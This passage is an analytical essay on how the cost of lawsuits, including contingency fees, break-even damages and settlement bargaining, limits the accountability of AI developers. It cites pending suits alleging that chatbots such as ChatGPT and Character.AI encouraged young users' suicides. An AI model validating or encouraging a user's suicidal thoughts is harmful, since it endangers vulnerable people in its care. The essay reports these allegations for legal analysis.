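# How the Cost of Litigation Shapes the Accountability of AI Developers

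## How a lawsuit against an AI company works and who pays for it

When an AI system injures someone, that person, or their family if they have died, can ask a court to make the company behind it pay compensation. Lawyers call the wrong a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim money from whoever caused it. The injured person (the plaintiff) can start the case without the agreement of a prosecutor or regulator, but has to gather the evidence and pay for the case, or find someone else who will. Lawyers usually defend tort law on the grounds that it compensates people for their losses and gives companies a reason to take care, but it does neither if plaintiffs cannot afford to sue.

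The company being sued may be the developer, which builds the AI model, or a deployer, a business that uses the model on its customers, workers or patients. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, so a suit over ChatGPT is fairly simple to follow. Christopher and Alicia Shamblin sued OpenAI in California after their son Zane died by suicide in mid-2025, aged 23. They say that ChatGPT encouraged him over months and then in a final four-hour conversation. Their case is at an early stage, so this section uses older litigation against another chatbot company and against social media platforms to describe the later stages.

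### Finding a lawyer

The Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm represent the Shamblins. In a memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the first two say they had been investigating chatbot injuries since July 2024 and had filed the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company that October. They had already retained several experts and were investigating dozens of other claims. A lawyer new to the field would have to pay to acquire all that knowledge before filing a suit.

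Few firms take these cases, and the same ones appear repeatedly. Both groups signed a complaint in May 2026 over a 19-year-old student's death, together with a Yale Law School project, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The Shamblins' agreement with their lawyers is private, but American injury lawyers ordinarily work for a contingency fee. They take a share of the money recovered, often a third and sometimes 40 percent if the case goes to trial, and no fee if the case is lost. The fee covers the lawyers' time but not expenses such as filing fees, court reporters, travel and, above all, expert witnesses, who charge whether or not the case succeeds. The law firm normally advances this money. The American Bar Association's model rules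 of conduct, which most states follow in some form, let the firm make repayment depend on the result, so that the firm bears the expenses if the case is lost. Some agreements instead require the client to repay them even if the case is lost.

Suppose a case settles for $900,000 after the plaintiff's law firm has advanced $150,000 in expenses. If the firm's fee is one-third of the whole settlement, it takes $300,000 and recovers its $150,000, leaving the client $450,000. If the agreement deducts expenses before calculating the fee, the fee drops to $250,000 and the client keeps $500,000. If the case fails, the firm loses the $150,000 and perhaps some years of work.

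The fee comes out of the client's compensation because, under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The loser does usually owe the winner some smaller costs, such as filing and transcript fees. A family that sues OpenAI therefore does not have to pay OpenAI's lawyers if it loses, but it normally cannot recover its own lawyers' fees from OpenAI if it wins.

England and much of Europe start from the opposite rule, under which the loser pays the winner's reasonable legal costs as well as its own. Whether this helps a plaintiff depends on her chance of winning. If she funds her own case and each side spends $100,000, the American rule costs her $100,000 whatever happens. A full loser-pays rule costs her nothing if she wins and $200,000 if she loses, so with a probability *p* of winning, her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × $200,000. That is $40,000 at an 80 percent chance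 of winning and $140,000 at 30 percent, and the two rules cost her the same at 50 percent. If the defendant spends $300,000 instead, loser-pays is cheaper for her only if her chance of winning is above 75 percent, and nobody can be that sure of a new kind of claim.

In practice, European rules soften this. Germany ties the lawyers' fees a winner can recover to a statutory scale, which at least makes the exposure predictable. England has exempted most injury and fatal accident claims since 2013, so a claimant who loses one generally does not pay the defendant's costs unless the claim was dishonest or another exception applies. Fear of a large costs order would therefore be only a weak deterrent to a claim like the Shamblins' in England.

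### The complaint and what it must establish

The Shamblins' lawyers filed their complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, on November 6, 2025. It names three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), counted nine claims in it. Two concern the death itself: a wrongful death claim for the family's own loss, and a survival claim for what Zane could have sued for had he lived. Others rest on consumer law and on products liability, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from a defective product. The court's filing fee is a few hundred dollars. Most of the work at this stage is reading months of chat records and fitting them to legal claims, and the plaintiffs' firms bear the cost of that time.

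Several of the claims are for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show four things.

The plaintiff must first prove duty, meaning that the law required the defendant to take care for the safety of people like the plaintiff. The second element is breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. The Shamblins say that OpenAI's system built up a detailed record of their son's suicidal thoughts and kept validating them. The plaintiff must also prove causation, that the breach brought about the harm, and damage, an actual loss for which courts award money, such as a death. Causation is likely to be the hardest to prove, because a person who dies by suicide has usually had other troubles, and the defence will point to them.

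### The motion to dismiss

Before anyone exchanges evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to throw the case out. This request is called a demurrer in California's courts and a motion to dismiss in federal courts. The judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks whether the defendant would then be liable. At this stage, each side pays its lawyers to research and argue points of law and spends little or nothing on evidence.

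The leading example for chatbots is Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who had started using the Character.AI app at 14. She sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions the following May, after an amended complaint, several rounds of briefs and a hearing. The case had then been running for seven months, and neither side had yet proved any facts.

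Garcia argued that the company's control over its app gave it a duty like that of a hospital holding a patient, but the court found that she had cited no authority for this. It accepted her broader argument that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. The judge let most of her claims proceed but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge also declined to decide "at this stage" whether a chatbot's output is speech, which left the defendants' free speech argument open. The founders also disputed the court's power over them personally. The judge gave Garcia 90 days to collect evidence on that question alone, after which the founders could raise it again. A well-funded defendant can raise many such points, and the plaintiff's firm has to pay for the work of answering each one.

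Surviving this stage makes later cases easier to finance. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman predicted that the ruling would lead lawyers to bring more suits, though he warned that such early wins might turn out to be "false hope". The number of suits has since grown, as he expected. In November 2025, the plaintiffs' firms asked the California courts to group eight ChatGPT cases, and the judge's order of February 2026 covered twelve. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. Wider use of chatbots would also have increased the number of suits, so the ruling cannot explain all of the growth.

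The legal duty of AI companies is far from settled. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a Florida suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Discovery and expert reports

If a case survives, it moves into discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. Lawyers send written questions, review the responses and take depositions, which are interviews under oath before a court reporter. In the United States, the side that holds the documents normally pays to find and produce them, and the side that calls a deposition pays to have it recorded. Each side pays its own lawyers to review the material and attend the depositions.

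In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, the plaintiffs' firms estimated that preparing the first eight ChatGPT cases for trial would involve terabytes of records and depositions of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The firms had reason to stress the burden because they were asking the court to put the cases under one judge. But even if each of those 60 depositions took one lawyer only an eight-hour day, with no preparation, the total would be 480 hours, or 60 hours per case if the eight cases shared the work. A family suing alone would still need most of the company and expert testimony, and its lawyers would have to do that work themselves.

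Experts then write reports on questions that a jury cannot judge without help, such as how the product worked and whether it could have caused the injury. The plaintiff's firm pays its experts as they work, so this is one of the first stages at which it must spend substantial cash as well as time. The defendant can ask the court to exclude the experts, and a plaintiff left without an expert on causation often has no case. Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* reports that social media companies tried and failed to have experts excluded in the California litigation over harm to young users.

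### Summary judgment, trial or settlement, appeal

Once the evidence has been gathered, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. This resembles the motion to dismiss, except that the judge now examines the evidence instead of assuming the complaint's factual claims are true. The plaintiff's firm has by then paid for discovery and its experts' reports, so losing at this stage costs it far more than losing on a motion to dismiss.

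The social media companies lost this motion too. Panish's *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025), an announcement from a plaintiffs' law firm, lists Meta, Snap, Google and ByteDance as defendants in three bellwether cases (cases tried first to show what the rest of a large group may be worth). Claims Journal (2025) reported that the judge thought a jury could properly consider whether design features such as endless scrolling had contributed to the harm. Verdicts against social media companies followed in California and New Mexico in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center opened in 2021 to bring such claims, so it waited about five years to see how a jury would decide them.

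Trial is the most expensive stage. Lawyers prepare witnesses, bring experts to court and do little else for weeks. The parties can avoid this by settling, which they can do at any point. The defendant usually pays an agreed sum and admits nothing, and the contingency lawyer's share comes out of that sum. After a verdict the loser can appeal, and a winning plaintiff and her lawyers generally aren't paid until the appeal is over. Chatbot cases seem especially likely to be appealed because higher courts have decided so little about them.

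The families suing over ChatGPT have not got that far. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge now in charge of the grouped cases approved a leadership team of plaintiffs' lawyers in August 2026. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The Shamblins had filed their suit almost thirteen months earlier.

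### What civil cases cost

Good figures on the cost of lawsuits are scarce, and there seem to be none for a chatbot case taken to a verdict. The most useful general estimates are old. Hannaford-Agor and Waters surveyed members of a national association of experienced trial lawyers in summer 2012 for *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (National Center for State Courts, 2013). They asked how many hours each task takes in a "typical" case, multiplied the hours by the lawyers' billing rates, and added expert fees. The totals here are sums of the figures in that report's tables, in 2012 dollars, and cover one side of a case that goes through trial and post-trial work.

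| Type of case | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident | $18,000 | $43,000 | $109,000 |
| Injury on someone's premises | $22,000 | $54,000 | $155,000 |
| Real property dispute | $29,000 | $66,000 | $158,000 |
| Employment dispute | $36,000 | $88,000 | $211,000 |
| Breach of contract | $35,000 | $91,000 | $210,000 |
| Professional malpractice | $54,000 | $122,000 | $328,000 |

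The low column combines the 25th percentiles of hours, rates and expert fees, and the high column combines the 75th. This exaggerates the spread somewhat, because a case that takes many hours doesn't necessarily have expensive lawyers.

Malpractice suits are probably the most similar to chatbot death claims, because both need experts to say what proper care would have been. The median cost of a malpractice suit breaks down by stage as follows, assuming a fifth of the expert fees fall in discovery and the rest at trial, the split Hannaford-Agor and Waters used for car accident cases.

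| Stage | Hours, lawyers and paralegals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 40 | $7,300 |
| Discovery | 120 | $28,900 |
| Settlement talks | 27 | $5,200 |
| Pretrial motions, including summary judgment | 50 | $9,100 |
| Trial | 200 | $65,600 |
| After the verdict, including any appeal | 35 | $6,100 |

More than half the money goes on the trial, which explains much of the pressure to settle before it.

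These numbers may be unreliable. Only 312 of the association's roughly 6,500 members answered, 110 of them only in part. Many found it hard to picture a typical case, and lawyers who work on contingency often had no hourly rate to give. Consumer prices have also risen by roughly 40% since 2012. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010) instead surveyed lawyers about actual federal cases that had closed in late 2008, but that method depends on what lawyers choose to report. Neither survey was about AI lawsuits. A first-of-its-kind suit with 15 experts, against a company that can afford to contest every point, very likely costs more than the top of the malpractice range, even if several families share the bill.

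The sums at stake in most injury cases are far smaller. *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts*, which covers cases that ended in 2012 and 2013, reports a median tort judgment of $6,000, about a seventh of the median cost of taking a car accident case through trial. The comparison is rough, because many of those judgments came without a trial, but it explains why lawyers turn down so many sound claims. As Hannaford-Agor and Waters observe, a contingency lawyer takes a case only if the likely fee is worth more than the time and money the case will take.

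A wrongful death claim can meet that threshold, and the Shamblins found three firms willing to take theirs. Someone who loses a job or a flat because of a faulty automated decision may have an equally strong legal claim but find no firm to take it. Pi and Proctor (2025) note in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that seeking redress for AI harm takes time, money, and technical and legal expertise, which can put it out of reach for people who are already disadvantaged. A right to compensation from an AI developer has effect only if someone will pay to enforce it, and for most kinds of AI harm it is unclear who would.

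## When a claim is worth more than it costs to bring

A law firm that works for a contingency fee has to decide, before it knows much about a case, whether the fee is likely to cover what the case will cost. A short formula describes most of that decision. Let *p* be the chance of recovering money, *D* the damages recovered if the case succeeds, *a* the firm's share of those damages, and *C* the firm's cost, counting both its lawyers' time and the expenses it advances. The firm can expect a fee of *a* × *p* × *D*, so it takes the case when

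*a* × *p* × *D* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *a* × *p* gives the break-even damages, the smallest loss for which the firm can expect to cover its cost:

break-even damages = *C* / (*a* × *p*)

Suppose a law firm would spend $400,000 to sue an AI developer over an injury, has a 40 percent chance of recovering damages, and takes 40 percent of any recovery as its fee. These numbers are illustrative. The firm expects to earn 16 cents per dollar of damages (0.4 × 0.4), so it breaks even at $2.5 million in damages ($400,000 / 0.16) and would turn away a family that had lost $2 million.

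A plaintiff who could pay for the same case herself would keep all the damages, so she would break even at only $400,000 / 0.4, or $1 million. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, explains that a contingency lawyer bears the full cost of a case but gets only a fraction of the gain, and so may refuse claims that are worth more than they cost. In the example, these are the claims with damages between $1 million and $2.5 million.

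### What moves the threshold

The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Change | Break-even damages |
|---|---|
| None (*C* = $400,000, *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.4) | $2.5 million |
| Cost falls to $200,000 | $1.25 million |
| Cost rises to $800,000 | $5 million |
| Chance of recovery rises to 80% | $1.25 million |
| Chance of recovery falls to 20% | $5 million |
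| Fee falls to one-third | $3 million |
| Fee falls to 25% | $4 million |

Halving the chance of recovery doubles the damages needed to make a claim worth bringing, just as doubling the cost does. This matters for new kinds of claims because the plaintiff has to succeed on every element. If she has an 80 percent chance of proving each of the four elements of negligence, and the chances are independent, she has only a 41 percent chance of proving them all.

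Lawyers seem to charge much the same share in every case and choose their cases carefully, rather than charging a larger share to make up for long odds. Legal Newsline's *New York contingency fee lawyers not offering discounts, study shows* (2025) describes a study by researchers in California, who obtained fee records for nearly 300,000 cases filed in part of New York City from 2004 to 2013. They found that lawyers charged the full one-third that state rules allow in virtually every injury case. A lawyer already charging the legal maximum cannot raise the fee to make a risky case worthwhile.

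The formula leaves out several factors, including the recovery of expenses and delay. A firm that wins usually recovers its expenses from the client's share. If $150,000 of the $400,000 is expenses, the firm loses that part only when the case fails, so its expected cost drops to $340,000 and it breaks even at about $2.1 million. Delay raises the break-even point. If the firm spends its money two years, on average, before the fee arrives, and could have earned 10 percent a year on it elsewhere, the original break-even point of $2.5 million rises to about $3 million.

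The terms also affect one another. Spending more on experts may improve the odds, and a defendant that contests everything can raise the plaintiff's cost. A firm can limit its spending by dropping a case that goes badly. It may also take a case that will probably lose money if what it learns, or a favourable ruling, would make later cases cheaper. The firms that filed the first chatbot suits may well have reasoned this way, but they have not published their calculations.

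### Negative-value claims

A negative-value claim is a valid claim that costs more to pursue than the plaintiff can expect to recover. The obvious cause is a small loss. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Joe, whose airline cancels his $50 flight and will not refund him. A lawyer would charge him $500, so he has no financial reason to hire one even if he is certain to win.

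High costs can also make a serious loss not worth suing over. A claim for $100,000 that the plaintiff is sure to win is worth bringing if it costs $30,000, but not if it costs $200,000. A law firm on a 40 percent fee would clear $10,000 at the lower cost, but would need damages of $500,000 to break even at the higher one.

AI can make a cheap claim expensive to prove. Suppose a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $100,000 operation. If an employee misread the file, the plaintiff may be able to prove it with the file and one deposition. If a purchased AI system made the decision, she may need documents from the company that built it and an expert to test how it treats cases like hers. Amir and colleagues argue that the cost of establishing liability for AI errors is often prohibitive for this reason. They are arguing for insurance as an alternative to lawsuits and give no figures,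 but their reasoning is plausible wherever the plaintiff has to explain how a model reached its output. When many plaintiffs have the same complaint, they can sometimes share that cost.

### What cost does to a settlement

Most claims settle, including at least 85 percent of those in the New York records that Legal Newsline describes. The cost of litigation affects the settlement amount because each side compares an offer with what it would gain or lose by going to trial.

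Shavell gives the example of a $100,000 claim. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning and would spend $20,000 on a trial, so she will accept anything above $50,000 ($70,000 − $20,000). The defendant puts her chance at 50 percent and would spend $25,000, so it will pay up to $75,000 ($50,000 + $25,000). Any sum in between leaves both better off than a trial. If the defendant put her chance at only 20 percent, it would pay no more than $45,000 and the two could not agree. In general, a settlement is possible unless the plaintiff's estimate of the likely award exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs.

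Bargaining determines where in the range they settle. Suppose both sides expect an award of $50,000, each would spend $10,000 on a trial, and they split the difference. The range runs from $40,000 to $60,000, and they settle at $50,000. If a trial would cost the plaintiff $30,000 instead, she would accept as little as $20,000, and the midpoint would fall to $40,000. She would get $10,000 less even though her claim is just as strong. Similarly, Joe would take almost any offer from the airline if he needed a $500 lawyer, but if an AI legal adviser let him file for $10, he could hold out for something near the value of his claim.

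A contingency fee adds a conflict between lawyer and client. Suppose a firm charging a 40 percent fee has a $2.5 million claim with a 40 percent chance of success, and still has $200,000 to spend on the case when the defendant offers $700,000. The firm would get $280,000 immediately by settling. A trial would bring it an expected fee of $400,000, or $200,000 after the remaining expenses, so it prefers to settle. The client would get $420,000 from the settlement, but her expected share from a trial is $600,000, and the trial costs her nothing extra. The decision is legally hers, though she will probably rely on the firm's advice, and she may reasonably prefer a certain sum to a gamble.

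### Which threats to sue are credible

A defendant has less reason to pay a plaintiff who would drop the case if refused. A plaintiff's threat to continue is credible only if continuing would leave her better off than dropping the case. By this reasoning, negative-value claims, which cost more to pursue than they are expected to recover, should bring in nothing, even when they are valid. Economists have found several reasons why some of these claims still bring in money.

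One reason a claim not worth trying can still bring a settlement is that the defendant may not know which claims are worth trying. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) describes plaintiffs who would never go to trial but sue in the hope of an offer. Shavell gives an example in which nine plaintiffs in ten have lost $100,000 and the tenth has lost $20,000. A trial costs each plaintiff $30,000, so only those with large losses would go through with one. If the defendant cannot tell them apart and would spend $25,000 defending each trial, refusing everyone costs it an average of $112,500 per claim. Offering everyone $70,000 is cheaper, so the plaintiff with the small loss gets $70,000 as well. Once more than about 44 percent of plaintiffs have small losses, the defendant does better to refuse them all.

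Shavell also describes groundless claims that are cheap to file and expensive to answer, which a defendant may pay to settle just to avoid the cost of a defence. Claims over injuries from AI fit this description poorly, because the plaintiff normally has to spend heavily herself before she can win.

Whether a threat to sue is credible also depends on when the costs fall due. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, points out that the parties pay for a lawsuit in stages. Suppose the expected award is $100,000 and each side would spend $140,000 of its own money, half on discovery and half on trial. If the plaintiff had to commit all $140,000 at once, her threat would not be credible. But after discovery she has only $70,000 left to spend, so going to trial is worthwhile. At that point she would accept as little as $30,000 and the defendant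 would pay up to $170,000, so if they split the difference they settle at $100,000. Both sides can foresee this settlement, and it exceeds the $70,000 she must spend to reach it, so her threat is credible from the start. In a companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk shows that dividing the costs into more stages can help the plaintiff and never hurts her.

A contingency fee weakens this effect. A firm working for 40 percent would expect to receive only $40,000 from that trial but would have to spend $70,000 on it. A defendant that knows this may doubt that the firm will continue, although a court may not let the firm withdraw shortly before trial. The firm also has to find the first $70,000.

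In these models, the defendant never faces another similar case. Shavell notes that a company may pay more than a claim is worth to avoid a loss that would invite further suits, or may discourage such suits by fighting a claim it could settle cheaply. With dozens of similar suits pending or expected, OpenAI could have either motive.

### Which malpractice cases lawyers refuse

There seems to be no survey of the AI cases that lawyers turn down. The closest evidence comes from medical malpractice, where plaintiffs also depend on expensive experts. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports the results of an online questionnaire emailed to 23,026 addresses in May 2012. Shepherd received 464 completed replies, including 259 from lawyers who mainly represented injured patients. Her findings on refusals come from those 259 lawyers. She could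 not calculate a response rate because many addresses were dead or belonged to lawyers who did no malpractice work. Lawyers worried about their practices may have been more likely to answer.

About 77 percent of the patients' lawyers said they rejected more than nine in ten of the cases they screened. When Shepherd asked for their main reason, 39 percent said the damages were too small and 12 percent said the case was too complex and expensive. Nearly all the rest named weak evidence of malpractice or causation, so these rejections don't show that nine in ten valid claims go without a lawyer.

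Shepherd then asked the lawyers for the smallest potential award they would consider at three different chances of winning. The last column of the table shows the median answer multiplied by the chance of winning and by 35 percent, the average fee her respondents reported for settlements.

| Chance of winning | Median minimum damages | Lawyers wanting $500,000 or more | Expected fee at the median |
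|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $250,000 | 28% | $83,000 |
| 51% | $500,000 | 71% | $89,000 |
| 25% | $1,000,000 | 83% | $88,000 |

The expected fee at lawyers' threshold for taking a case is about the same whatever the odds of winning, as the break-even formula predicts. It also falls between the average costs they reported for a case that settled ($58,000) and for one they won at trial ($97,000), but this is weaker evidence for the formula because Shepherd did not ask separately about the value of lawyers' time. Some lawyers were more cautious than the formula implies, and 19 percent would refuse a case with a 25 percent chance of winning no matter how large the damages.

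These answers are self-reported, but other surveys found similar results. Shepherd cites an earlier survey by RAND, a research institute, in which 53 percent of malpractice lawyers said they would automatically reject a case worth less than $250,000. Garber, Greenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Do Noneconomic Damages Caps and Attorney Fee Limits Reduce Access to Justice*, gave 965 plaintiffs' lawyers descriptions of hypothetical cases and asked how likely they were to accept each one. The lawyers were more willing when the expected fee per hour was higher. All the cases had merit, so weak evidence cannot explain the refusals.

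Shepherd goes further, concluding that 95 percent of malpractice victims would struggle to find a lawyer unless their damages were well above the typical amount for their injury. She bases this on a comparison of the $250,000 threshold with insurers' records of the median payment for each type of injury. But those payments went to people who had brought claims, nearly always with a lawyer. The median payment for a death was $150,000 or less, so lawyers evidently take many cases that end below the threshold. They may have hoped for more, or expected to settle quickly and cheaply. The 95 percent figure is therefore probably too high, though the survey is good evidence that people with small claims have trouble finding a lawyer.

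### Whose losses count for less

Damages for an injury usually include lost earnings, so the same injury is worth more to a lawyer when the injured person has a high income and many working years ahead. Suppose an AI system's error gives three people the same disabling injury, and each is due $600,000 for medical costs and pain. A 35-year-old who earned $80,000 a year and had 30 years left to work has also lost $2.4 million in earnings, before any discount for receiving the money early, for a total of $3 million. The total is $1.5 million for someone of the same age who earned $30,000 a year, and $600,000 for a retired person. If a lawyer needs damages of $2.5 million to break even, only the highest earner will find one.

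Laws that cap damages for pain and suffering widen this gap, because those damages make up most of what people with low earnings can claim. Shepherd describes a study that questioned the same 60 Texas lawyers in 2000 and 2006, before and after the state imposed a $250,000 cap in malpractice cases. The lawyers became less willing to take each of three hypothetical patients' cases, and the drop was largest for patients with small financial losses. California caps these damages in malpractice cases and also limits lawyers' fees. RAND (2004) examined 257 verdicts there from 1995 to 1999 and found that the two limits together cut the plaintiffs' lawyers' fees by 60 percent. A cut of that size would reduce the expected fee on a $2.5 million claim in the base example from $400,000 to $160,000.

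A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, cites a 2000 malpractice study that identified poverty and old age as risk factors for having a worthy claim and getting nothing. It also cites work by Lucinda Finley indicating that caps on damages shut out more women and children.

The value of a child's claim depends largely on the injury. Shepherd quotes a malpractice lawyer who gave the example of a brain-damaged baby needing round-the-clock care as a good case, because the care costs so much. When a child dies, there is no future care to pay for, and the child's lost earnings are hard to prove. Several of the chatbot suits concern teenagers who died. The plaintiffs' lawyers in those suits are presumably counting on damages for the family's loss of companionship, on punitive damages (extra sums meant to punish the defendant), or on an early win that would help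 later cases.

### Too many suits and too few

Shavell has argued since *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (1981) that a claim's validity does not necessarily mean it ought to reach court, because a plaintiff's reasons for suing differ from society's. A plaintiff ignores the legal costs that her suit imposes on the defendant and the courts, which can lead to too many suits. She also ignores the benefit to other people if the threat of being sued makes companies more careful, which can lead to too few.

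His 2003 work has an example of each, and in both the victim is certain to win. In one, an accident causes a $10,000 loss and happens 10 percent of the time whatever anyone does. Suing costs the victim $3,000, and the defence costs $2,000. Every victim sues, since $10,000 is more than $3,000, and society spends an average of $500 on lawyers (10 percent of the combined $5,000) without preventing any accidents.

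In the other example, the loss is only $1,000, and the injurer could cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $10. A victim would have to spend $3,000 to recover $1,000, so victims don't sue, the injurer has no reason to spend the $10, and accidents cost an average of $100. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution. The average total cost would then be $70, with $10 for the precaution and $60 for the 1 percent chance of a $1,000 loss and $5,000 in legal costs. Suing would be worthwhile for society even though each suit costs five times what it recovers, because the threat of suits would prevent most of the accidents.

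Many small AI harms could resemble the second example. A company whose screening software wrongly rejects job applicants may be able to fix the fault cheaply, while no single applicant has lost enough to justify the cost of a case. Whether a claim with negative value is worth subsidising depends on how much harm the threat of suits would prevent, and at what cost.

Shavell suspects that there is too much litigation over defective products, because a company that injures its customers already stands to lose business, but he acknowledged that studies of the question were surprisingly scarce. The argument also depends on customers learning which products are dangerous, which is doubtful for a chatbot whose harmful conversations take place in private. Shavell does not apply the argument to people who are not the company's customers, since without liability the company has no financial reason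 to protect them. The rejected job applicants are in that position because the employer bought the software.

Shavell sees no simple rule that would produce the right number of suits. Making losers pay the winner's costs, for example, would encourage strong claims whether or not they made anyone safer. To set the right number, a government would have to know what precautions cost and how well they work. He thinks legislatures could more plausibly judge this for whole categories of cases than judges could for individual ones. For most AI harms, probably nobody outside the developers has that information yet.

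## Negligence, products liability and strict liability compared by cost of proof

Much of a case's cost depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. Lawyers can choose among several legal theories and usually plead more than one. This section compares them using one hypothetical case, loosely based on the pending ChatGPT suits. A 19-year-old tells a chatbot over several weeks that he wants to die. The chatbot's replies encourage him, and he kills himself. His parents sue the developer, which also runs the chatbot.

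Under every theory, including strict liability, the parents need the conversation records and proof that the chatbot contributed to their son's death. The records are cheap if the parents can get into his account. Proving causation is expensive, because a psychiatrist will probably have to review his medical history and explain why he would have lived without the chatbot's encouragement. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own free act, which broke the chain of causation. Many have relaxed that rule, but the developer will still raise it.

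| Theory | What the parents must prove besides causation and loss | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less care than a reasonable company would | Internal documents, depositions, an expert on safety practice |
| Design defect, risk-utility test | The design's risks outweighed its benefits, usually because a safer design was available | An engineer to identify and test the safer design |
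| Design defect, consumer-expectations test | The chatbot was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | Little beyond the conversation records |
| Failure to warn | The developer should have known of the risk, and a proper warning would have changed what happened | Internal documents, perhaps an expert on warnings |
| Manufacturing defect | This copy of the product departed from its intended design | Little, but the theory fits software badly |
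| Abnormally dangerous activity | Releasing a chatbot is such an activity | Legal argument |
| Vicarious liability | The chatbot did something that would be a tort if an employee had done it | Legal argument, and evidence of how a careful adviser would have replied |

### Proving carelessness

The law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that already clearly applies to AI developers. Breach is the expensive element to prove, because the plaintiff has to find out what the developer tested, what its staff knew and why it released the model anyway. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. Alleging this in a complaint costs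 little, but proving it requires internal emails, depositions of the people involved and an expert who can say what a careful developer would have done.

Ramakrishnan expects that families with facts this bad will usually find enough evidence of carelessness. He worries instead that the expense of finding it will lower their settlements or deter them from suing. His evidence that they will succeed is weak. He cites Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, but she had not yet had to prove any facts when the suit survived the motion to dismiss.

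By a rough calculation, if a family did not have to prove breach, the damages at which its law firm breaks even would fall by about half. Suppose the family has an 80 percent chance of proving each of the four elements of negligence, the firm takes 40 percent of any damages, and the case costs the firm $400,000, including $150,000 to prove breach. The firm has a 41 percent chance of winning and breaks even at damages of about $2.4 million. Without the need to prove breach, the chance of winning rises to 51 percent, the cost falls to $250,000, and the firm breaks even at about $1.2 million.

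Strict liability would probably save less on the cost of proof than it appears to. Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and juries tend to award more for pain and suffering when they are angry. A plaintiff's law firm with a strong case would therefore still look for evidence of carelessness, even if it could win without any.

### Why a design claim can cost as much as negligence

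Products liability is often called strict because the plaintiff need not show that the maker was careless. But she must show that the product was defective, and proving that a design was defective can be nearly the same as proving carelessness.

Many states use a risk-utility test, which compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. The American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law influence courts, adopted a version in 1998 under which the plaintiff must normally identify a reasonable alternative design. For a chatbot, this might be a filter that detects suicidal talk and ends the conversation, or different standing instructions to the model. The parents' expert would have to show that the developer could have built the alternative at the time, at an acceptable cost, without spoiling the product for other users, and that it would probably have changed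 these conversations. A negligence case depends on much the same questions, so Ramakrishnan classes the test as close to negligence. He cites work on car recalls which found that plaintiffs usually have to hire an engineer or other expert to meet it.

The test is easier for plaintiffs in California. Under the state's standard jury instruction, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents could in theory win without proposing an alternative design, but the developer would call its own experts, and the parents' firm would have to pay an expert to rebut them.

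A design claim may also fail to address the developer's actual mistake. Developers write a model's standing instructions, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers inside it by trial and error. Ramakrishnan argues that if the mistake was to release the model after too little testing, asking jurors about "an alternative design" is likely to confuse them, whereas under the negligence instruction they decide directly whether the company behaved reasonably.

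The consumer-expectations test is much cheaper to meet. The jury asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect, and few people expect a chatbot to encourage suicide, so the conversation records might be almost enough evidence. However, some states do not use this test, and California's Supreme Court, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), reserved it for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. A developer will say that a large language model is too complicated for that. The parents would answer that jurors don't need to understand a model to know that it should not urge someone to die. If the judge sides with the developer, the parents will still have to pay for an engineer.

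### Warnings and faulty copies

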